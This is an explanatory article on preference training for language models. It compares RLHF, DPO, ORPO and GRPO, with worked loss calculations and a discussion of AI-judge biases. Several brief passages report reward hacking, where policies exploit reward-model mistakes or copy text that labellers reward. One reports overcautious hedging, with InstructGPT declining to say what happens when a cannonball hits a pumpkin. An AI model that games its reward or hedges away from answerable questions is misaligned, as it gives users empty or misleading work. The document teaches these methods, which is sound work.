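# ORPO and RLHF compared: learning directly from preference pairs or through a reward model

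## Preference data, reward models and reference models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) are two methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. RLHF uses the judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It then adjusts the language model by trial and error until its answers score well. ORPO (2024) has no reward model. It adds one term to the loss of ordinary fine-tuning (the loss is the number that training minimizes) and learns directly from the judged answers. A third method, direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023), also drops the reward model but uses a frozen copy of the language model during training. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, the reinforcement learning term for any rule that chooses actions.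 Here the action is to pick the next piece of text.

### Preference pairs and the people or models who label them

All three methods learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a better response labeled "chosen" and a worse one labeled "rejected". In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g. The chosen poem begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule, while the rejected one begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", which breaks it at the first word. Nobody had to judge these poems, because Lambert prompted GPT-4.5-Preview once with the rule and once without, then paired both poems with the prompt that contains the rule. Pairs for math problems can also be made without anyone judging which response is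 better, by using a correct solution as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected.

Most prompts come with no such test. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Often a paid annotator makes this kind of choice, and may mark the strength of the preference on a five-point or eight-point scale before the trainers reduce it to a plain choice. Sometimes a user of a chat product chooses between two displayed answers. Increasingly, another AI model does the choosing. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), this cuts the cost of labelling considerably with comparable results.

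Lambert estimates that a small contract for human preference data costs around $500,000 and takes about six weeks to deliver, and expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches. Many new teams therefore skip human data altogether. The leading developers have not disclosed how they mix human and AI labels for their latest models.

Researchers ask people to compare answers rather than write good ones because comparing is much easier, just as it is much easier to tell a good poem from a bad one than to write the good one. But "chosen" means only "better than the alternative". Both answers in a pair may be wrong, or both excellent, and the label is the same in either case.

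### Response probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

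If a three-token response has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model gives the response their product, 0.18, as its probability. This product shrinks fast with length. A 300-token answer whose every token has a probability of 0.8 has a probability of about 10 to the power of −29, so software adds logarithms instead of multiplying. The shrinkage also makes long and short answers hard to compare by raw probability. ORPO therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 for the 300-token answer.

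Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. The loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the response's probability, so each training step makes every token in the response a little more likely given the prompt and the tokens before it. This works well enough that SFT usually comes before any training on preferences.

Given the goldfish pair, SFT would train on the poem in g and ignore the other, because its loss has no term for a rejected response. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the good poem must lower the total probability of other texts, but nothing in the loss directs the fall towards poems that break the rule. A rule-breaking poem that shares most of its wording with the good one may even become more likely. Srivastava and Aggarwal accept that supervised training can teach accuracy or safety where the examples display them,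 but say that it does not optimise for such qualities directly. A preference pair adds a specific response for the model to move away from.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose every response has a score r, with r_w for the chosen response (the winner) and r_l for the rejected one (the loser). Then

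P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_w − r_l), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 differ by 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69, so a labeller should pick the first response about 69 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

A reward model is a network that learns such scores. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes the typical reward model as a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Training adjusts the network so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probabilities to the choices the labellers made. The loss is the negative log of the probability given to the labeller's choice, which in the example is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the network had given 0.4 to the chosen response and 1.2 to the rejected one,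 the loss would be 1.17 and the correction larger.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Where labellers disagree, the fitted scores are a compromise. If labellers favour some responses for bad reasons, such as flattery or length, the scores reflect those reasons as well as the good ones.

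### Two extra networks with different jobs

Reward models and reference models are easy to confuse because, during the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, both are used alongside the policy, both usually stay unchanged, and both take in a response and output numbers. The reward model scores the response's quality. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, and it outputs ordinary text probabilities. It may well give the rule-breaking goldfish poem a higher probability than the poem in g, whereas a reward model that scored the rule-breaking poem higher would be faulty.

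A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained to maximize its score can drift into gibberish that earns a high reward. To keep the policy close to the reference model, RLHF subtracts from the reward a penalty based on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the two. One can estimate this divergence by sampling responses from the policy. For each response, one divides its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model and takes the logarithm, then averages the results. A response with a probability of 0.03 under the policy and 0.01 under the reference model contributes log 3, or about 1.1. If the two models are identical, the divergence is zero.

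DPO, whose paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", blurs the distinction a little. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert derives step by step the formula for the best policy under a given reward and KL penalty, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. DPO then uses the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's in place of a reward model's score. Computing that ratio requires both models, so the reference model still does not grade responses on its own.

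| Method | Reward model | Reference model | Stages | Online or offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | yes | yes | three: SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning | online |
| DPO | no | yes | two: SFT, then training on pairs | offline |
| ORPO | no | no | one: SFT and pairs together | offline |

Online training uses responses that the current policy has just generated, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. The table gives the standard form of each method, but implementations vary. RLHF is online only in its last stage, since its reward model is usually trained on a fixed set of pairs. Trainers can run DPO in rounds, with new pairs from the latest version of the model each time.

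Fixed datasets also differ in which models wrote the responses. Lambert stresses that preference pairs work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, but popular public datasets pool responses from many unrelated models. A comparison of RLHF and ORPO therefore varies the reward model, the reference model, the number of training stages and whether responses are generated during training. If one method does better, the result alone does not identify the cause.

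### Win rates and AI judges

Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so researchers mostly report win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge picks the new model's answer over a baseline's. Human judges are slow and expensive, so most published figures come from AI judges, language models that are given the prompt and both answers and pick the better one.

AlpacaEval is a widely used test of this kind. As *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

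This score was easy to inflate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own normal answers fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimated win rate at equal length. With this correction, the same model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

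The length correction is incomplete. An older GPT-4 version's score still rose from 21.6% to 33.8% when the prompt asked for detail instead of brevity, nearly as wide a swing as before the correction, though very terse answers may actually be worse. The correction did bring the ranking closer to human preferences. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models compared, that gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models that dropped the most places were open ones trained with RLHF, which suggests that some of their apparent progress came from longer answers.

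ArenaHard (in full, Arena-Hard-Auto) uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 mostly technical questions from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena. A judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale, twice, with the order reversed the second time. The Bradley–Terry model then converts the verdicts into a score for each model. Longer answers score higher here too. An instruction to give more detail raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 44.5 to 53.5. Li and colleagues also offer a style-controlled version that adjusts for length, headers, bold type and lists. With that adjustment, the same instruction lowered the score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. The style-controlled version has a 98.6% correlation with a human ranking adjusted in the same way, compared with 94.9% for the plain version.

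The preference for long answers has been documented since *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which named it verbosity bias. The paper also described position bias, a tendency to pick whichever answer comes first (or second). Position bias has since declined in good judges. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, five judges from 2026 changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

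Recent evidence conflicts on whether judges favor longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark with expert human verdicts, and found almost no correlation between extra length and winning, with values below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long, so that a fair verdict would be a tie. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter by a margin of 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40. Both models had shown almost no length bias in *Reliability without Validity*. The difference in design probably explains much of the conflict, because MT-Bench answers differ in quality, which can outweigh the effect of length, while Soumik's pairs give the judge little else on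 which to base a choice.

Two of Soumik's five judges did not favour padding. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, which were told to ignore length, marked padding down, even rejecting the better answer when it was padded. Soumik found a larger bias towards markdown formatting, which four of the five judges preferred far more often than two human annotators did. So the direction of the error depends on the judge and its instructions. GPT-4 models did much of the judging in 2024, when ORPO appeared, and a raw win rate from that year is hard to interpret without the average answer length.

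## InstructGPT: how RLHF trains a model through a reward model

Researchers first tried RLHF on video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. They trained a reward model on the answers while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to increase the reward it predicted. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task with no ready-made reward formula. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After training with 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its cheerful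 story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only had supervised training. Some of that advantage came from length. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

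### The data and results of InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3, which predicts how a text continues, and this is often different from following the instructions in it. When they asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version, wrote the story.

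About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. Each of the three training stages had its own set of prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website.

| Stage | Training prompts | From contractors | From customers | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | an example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
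| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The last stage uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could fit the rankings slightly better, but its training was less stable, and PPO would have needed much more compute.

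In tests on prompts from new customers, contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT to those from the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points), and 71% of the time (plus or minus 4) when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

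GPT-3 without fine-tuning is a weak baseline, though. InstructGPT also won 73.4% of comparisons against a 175-billion-parameter model trained with SFT alone, which is a better measure of what the reward model and PPO added. But this win rate combines the effects of the rankings and of reinforcement learning, because the SFT model had never seen the 33,000 ranked prompts. Separating the two effects would require training another model directly on the rankings, and DPO, which trains directly on preferences, did not appear until the following year.

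### From rankings to a reward model

Training starts with SFT on the example answers. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through them. The model began to overfit after the first pass, as measured by its loss on held-out examples, but the extra passes still raised human ratings. This loss was therefore a poor guide to what people preferred, and the team picked its final SFT models by reward-model score instead.

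To build the reward model, the InstructGPT team took a 6-billion-parameter language model and replaced its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The team used the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs in a ranking. At first they shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data because each answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step stopped the overfitting. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, the team then shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

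In a separate test of how well reward models predict contractors' choices, the team split the contractors into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as a second contractor's choice would, but were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

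### The PPO loop

The last stage trains the policy to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(policy, reference)

E is the average over prompts x from the dataset and the policy's responses y. The reward r(x, y) comes from the reward model, whose parameters are now fixed. KL(policy, reference) is the KL divergence between the policy and the frozen reference model, here the SFT model the policy started from, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from settling on one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

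PPO has the policy generate responses, then makes the tokens that led to good scores more likely. SFT can compute directly how a small change to the policy's parameters would change its loss, but PPO cannot do the same for the score, because the score depends on which tokens the policy picked, and a choice between tokens does not vary smoothly.

In each round of InstructGPT's training, the policy wrote 512 responses, each to a customer prompt. The reward model then scored each finished response. From this score the software subtracted the KL penalty, which it computed token by token as

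β log( policy's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token )

With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is mild. A response loses one point of reward only if its total log ratio reaches 50. For a 100-token response, that means the policy makes each token, on average, about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model does.

The raw score is a poor training signal, because some prompts are easier than others. A score of 1.1 may be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, to predict from the prompt and the text so far how much reward is still to come. InstructGPT's value model had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. For each token one can then calculate

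δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

where r_t is the reward at token t (the KL penalty with a minus sign, plus the reward model's score if the token is the last), V_t is the value model's prediction before the token and V_(t+1) its prediction after it. If a token raises the prediction from 0.3 to 0.9 and the penalty is negligible, δ_t is 0.6.

The token's advantage, A_t, is δ_t plus the δ of every later token, with weights that may shrink with distance. If the weights do not shrink, the predictions in between cancel out, and the advantage is the reward that followed minus the reward the value model predicted. For example, if the value model predicted 0.3 and the reward that followed was 1.1, the advantage is 0.8. A positive advantage means that the response went better than predicted from that token on.

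Last comes the update to the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize the average over all tokens of

min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

and software that minimizes a loss puts a minus sign in front. ρ_t is the token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. It starts at 1 and moves as the policy changes. The clip function replaces any value below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with that limit, and ε is usually 0.2, as it was for InstructGPT.

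Suppose a token has an advantage of 2 and its probability has already risen by half, so that ρ_t is 1.5. The two products are 3 and 2.4, and the minimum is 2.4. Raising the probability further doesn't change the minimum, so the token no longer affects the update. If ρ_t has instead dropped to 0.5 because of changes made for other tokens, the products are 1 and 1.6. The minimum is now the unclipped product, which still grows with ρ_t, so the update pushes the probability back up. A token with a negative advantage stops affecting the update once its probability has fallen by 20%. PPO thus ignores changes beyond the limit only when they would improve the objective.

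Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With ε set to 0.2, clipping averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, mostly because the policy for one task became far worse during training. The networks were tiny and controlled simulated bodies, so the gap may not be the same size for language models.

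Clipping limits the size of each step by comparing the policy with its version from a few updates earlier. Many small steps could still take the policy far from the SFT model it started as. The KL penalty limits this total distance by comparing the policy with the SFT model throughout training.

The team trained InstructGPT on 256,000 responses in this way, about eight for each prompt, in 500 rounds of 512. They split each round into eight updates. ρ_t is exactly 1 only in the first update of a round, so clipping matters for the other seven.

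This training also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation below GPT-3's, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Increasing β did not fully reverse this loss and substantially reduced the reward. Mixing in ordinary next-token training on text from GPT-3's original dataset worked better, and the name InstructGPT refers to the models trained with this mixture.

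### The policy that RLHF aims for

PPO reaches its goal by trial and error, but one can also work out on paper which policy would maximize the objective. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and ref(y) for the reference model's. The objective is then a sum over all possible responses:

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

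− β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), except that the latter does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution, q(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π, q)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore q, the reference probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

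If a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, their multipliers at β = 1 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(r/β), β = 1 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 10 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.0000 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.0001 |
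| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.9999 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 for A, B and C. C is now the most likely response, but the policy still writes A almost one time in five. Always writing C would get a reward of 2, but subtracting the KL divergence from the reference model, which is log 5, or 1.61, would leave 0.39, less than the reference model's own 0.7. The best policy, which is the one computed here, gets log 2.79, or 1.03.

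With β at 10 the policy hardly changes, and with β at 0.1 it writes C almost every time. How safe a low β is therefore depends on how accurate the reward model is. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on the reward, so a response with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. In this sense RLHF shifts probability among responses that the SFT model could already have written, though some may have been too rare for anyone to have seen.

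Ziegler and colleagues gave this formula in 2019 and used it to check PPO. Z can't be computed exactly for real text because it sums over every possible response, so they estimated the ideal reward by sampling many continuations and reweighting them. After two million training samples, a small model still fell well short of the ideal, but more training closed most of the gap. A model trained with PPO therefore approximates the optimum, and how closely depends on how long and how well the trainers ran PPO.

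### How DPO follows from the same optimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the formula backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

For response C in the example, this is log(0.53/0.2) plus log 2.79, or 0.97 + 1.03, which returns the reward of 2.

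The Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so the term that nobody could compute drops out. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, this leaves

P(y_w beats y_l) = sigmoid( β log( π(y_w | x) / ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / ref(y_l | x) ) )

DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs, with the policy being trained as π. A reward model is trained with the same loss, but here it trains the policy directly. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

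The derivation shows only that DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers correctly and training recovers their preferences exactly. With a finite dataset, many policies fit the pairs about equally well. Lambert notes one consequence. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two log ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in any pair. PPO can correct this drift because the policy soon generates some of those responses and the reward model scores them, whereas standard DPO generates no responses during training.

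### What a separate reward model makes possible

The clearest advantage of a reward model is that it can score responses no person has seen. InstructGPT's reward model scored 256,000 of them during PPO, a number comparable to the somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 answers that contractors had ranked to train it. The timing of the scores matters more than their number, because most of the ranked answers came from earlier SFT models, while the reward model scored the policy's current responses, including any new patterns that had emerged during training.

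Because the reward model scores the answers, the PPO stage could use prompts without labels. All 31,144 came from customers, whereas contractors had written most of the SFT prompts. A company with many users can collect plenty of such prompts and train on them without paying for more annotation. A method that learns directly from preference pairs cannot use a prompt until a person or a model has compared two answers to it.

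Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model's scores to choose between training runs for their baseline models. They used the scores to choose a prompt for GPT-3 as well. Two of the researchers competed to find the best instruction-following prompt, spending an hour each, and the team picked the one with the highest average score.

Because the reward model is a separate network, trainers can examine it before using it to train a policy. The test on left-out contractors is one example. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward model on summaries that people or software had deliberately altered, to see which changes affected its scores. DPO's implicit reward allows similar tests, but only after the policy has been trained, when any fault is already part of the model.

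Trainers can also replace the reward model and keep everything else. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times during a run, using new comparisons of the policy's latest output. For summaries, people preferred the resulting policy about two-thirds of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output. Retraining made no difference for the simpler style tasks. However, the repeated retraining was hard to debug, and the team recommended collecting labels in large batches, partly so that engineers could work on the reward model separately.

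None of this helps when the labels themselves are flawed. The summarization models in the same study learned to copy. On news articles, 98% of the sentences in their summaries came straight from the source, yet labellers preferred them to human-written summaries 84% of the time. The researchers suspected that labellers were mainly checking for copied text, because that is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. InstructGPT had a milder problem, excessive hedging. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues had told their labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging as a result. DPO or ORPO would have learned from the same labels, but RLHF adds a second source of error because the policy can also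 exploit the reward model's own mistakes.

### GRPO: a group of responses in place of a value model

The value model is the most awkward part of PPO. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it needs about as much memory and computation. Its task is also hard, because the reward model scores only the finished response but the value model has to make a prediction at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a value model.

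GRPO has the policy write several responses to the same prompt, 64 in DeepSeek's experiments, and scores them all. The group's average then does the job of the value model's prediction. For response i, with reward r_i,

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the response gets this same advantage. The clipped update stays as it is in PPO. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the loss as a term of its own, where it no longer affects the advantages. With this method DeepSeek raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Those gains are over the SFT model, so they show that GRPO works but not how it compares with PPO.

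Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. If seven are right, each right answer gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by 2 in the evenly split group and by 3 in the lopsided one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes this as a bias towards very easy and very hard prompts, at the expense of the prompts the policy could learn most from. The effect is moderate, since the average size of an advantage is still larger in the even group, at 1 against 0.66. Without the division, the average in the even group would be more than twice that in the lopsided one.

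GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty, which can encourage rambling. The variant Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") drops both divisions. Another variant, DAPO, changes the sampling to avoid groups in which all responses earn the same reward, since their advantages are all zero, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains.

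Leaving out such groups introduces its own bias, which *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, many groups of eight contain no right answer and give it no training signal. Among the groups with both right and wrong answers, the average success rate is about 18%, so the baseline is too high and right answers to hard problems get too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this bias but does not remove it.

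Giving all tokens the same advantage also means that when a wrong solution contains nine good steps and one bad one, GRPO makes all ten less likely. A value model could in principle distinguish the good steps from the bad one. DeepSeek also tried a reward model that scores each step, which restores some of this distinction but requires a way to judge unfinished solutions.

GRPO removes the value model but still needs a source of reward, which in the original experiments was a trained reward model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model of January 2025, DeepSeek replaced the reward model with rules that check the final answer and the format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the team did this because it had found that policies could exploit neural reward models in long training runs. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, needed both rules and reward models.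 According to the updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its first round of GRPO used only rules, and a later round added reward models trained on preferences to judge helpfulness and safety, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

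## How ORPO learns from pairs in a single stage

RLHF and DPO normally start from a model that has already had SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, examined how SFT affects the probability of rejected responses. They fine-tuned the language model OPT-350M on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of preference pairs from Anthropic. The probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and rejected responses sometimes ended up more likely than chosen ones.

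The SFT loss has no term that would prevent this, and two answers to the same prompt usually share much of their wording.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked the effect for longer. They fine-tuned six small models on 5,000 chosen responses and measured the probability of various other texts every 25 updates. Rejected responses and rephrasings of the chosen ones became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. Random shufflings of the chosen response's words only became less likely. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is that each update tends to raise the probability of text resembling the chosen response, but also puts downward pressure on every other response because probabilities sum to one. The upward effect fades as the model fits its examples, and the downward pressure then dominates.

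The rise in OPT-350M may therefore be limited to early training, and more SFT might have reversed it. But in the same experiments, longer SFT also made the models steadily more likely to answer one question with the chosen response to another, which Ren and Sutherland suggest as a source of hallucination.

Hong and colleagues instead modified SFT itself by adding a penalty for rejected responses. Earlier researchers had similarly reduced repetition by penalizing a model for giving high probability to tokens it had just written. That approach needs a list of unwanted tokens, but in a preference pair the rejected response already provides the unwanted text.

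### Building the loss

ORPO first computes the average log-probability of each response. For a response y of m tokens to a prompt x,

log P(y | x) = (1/m) Σ log π(token t | x, earlier tokens)

where π is the policy. P is then the geometric mean of the token probabilities. ORPO converts it to odds:

odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

A P of 0.5 gives odds of 1, 0.8 gives 4 and 0.95 gives 19. Because P is a per-token average, the odds don't measure how many times as likely the model is to generate the response as not to, although Hong and colleagues describe them that way. A 300-token answer with a P of 0.8 has odds of 4, but the model would almost never write exactly that answer. Without the averaging, using odds would have almost no effect, because the full probability of a long response is so close to zero that the odds would practically equal it.

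With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the odds ratio is

OR = odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)

and the preference term of the loss is

L_OR = −log sigmoid( log OR )

This is the loss that trains a reward model, with the log odds of each response in place of its score. The complete ORPO loss adds the term to the SFT loss with a weight λ (lambda):

L = L_SFT + λ L_OR

L_SFT is the negative average log-probability of the chosen response. Suppose the policy gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −1.0 and the rejected one −1.2.

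| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| P | 0.368 | 0.301 |
| Odds | 0.582 | 0.431 |

The odds ratio is 1.35, and its natural logarithm is 0.300. The sigmoid of 0.300 is 0.575, so L_OR, the negative logarithm of the sigmoid, is 0.554. With λ = 0.1, this term adds 0.055 to an SFT loss of 1.0, for a total of 1.055. L_OR would be 0.693 if the two responses were equally likely and 0.855 if their probabilities were swapped.

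Each training step runs both responses of every pair in the batch through the policy, computes this loss and updates the parameters. Hong and colleagues applied ORPO directly to pretrained models such as Mistral 7B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, so the models had to learn both this and the preferences in a single stage. Later users have also run ORPO after a separate SFT stage.

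Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, calls the weight λ "beta" and sets it to 0.1 in its example. The name can be confusing because DPO also uses "beta", for the strength of the pull towards the reference model.

### The gradient

The gradient of the loss shows how strongly training pushes on each response. Write z for log OR. The derivative of −log sigmoid(z) is −1/(1 + e^z), and e^z is the odds ratio itself, so the first factor is

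δ = 1 / (1 + OR)

with a minus sign in front. The second factor comes from the odds. Since log odds = log P − log(1 − P), a small rise in log P raises the log odds by 1 + P/(1 − P) times as much, which simplifies to 1/(1 − P). Putting the two together gives

∇L_OR = −δ [ ∇log P(y_w | x) / (1 − P(y_w | x)) − ∇log P(y_l | x) / (1 − P(y_l | x)) ]

Here ∇log P is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises log P fastest. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so it raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

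The factor δ scales the whole update according to how well the policy already separates the pair. It is 0.43 in the example, and it approaches 1 when the rejected response is far more likely and 0 when the chosen response is. DPO has a similar factor but measures the separation relative to the reference model. The policy and the reference model start out identical, so DPO's factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, even if the rejected response is already very unlikely. ORPO uses the policy's own probabilities, so its update for such a pair would be very small. If the rejected response in the example had a P of 0.02, its downward push would be 0.03 instead of 0.61.

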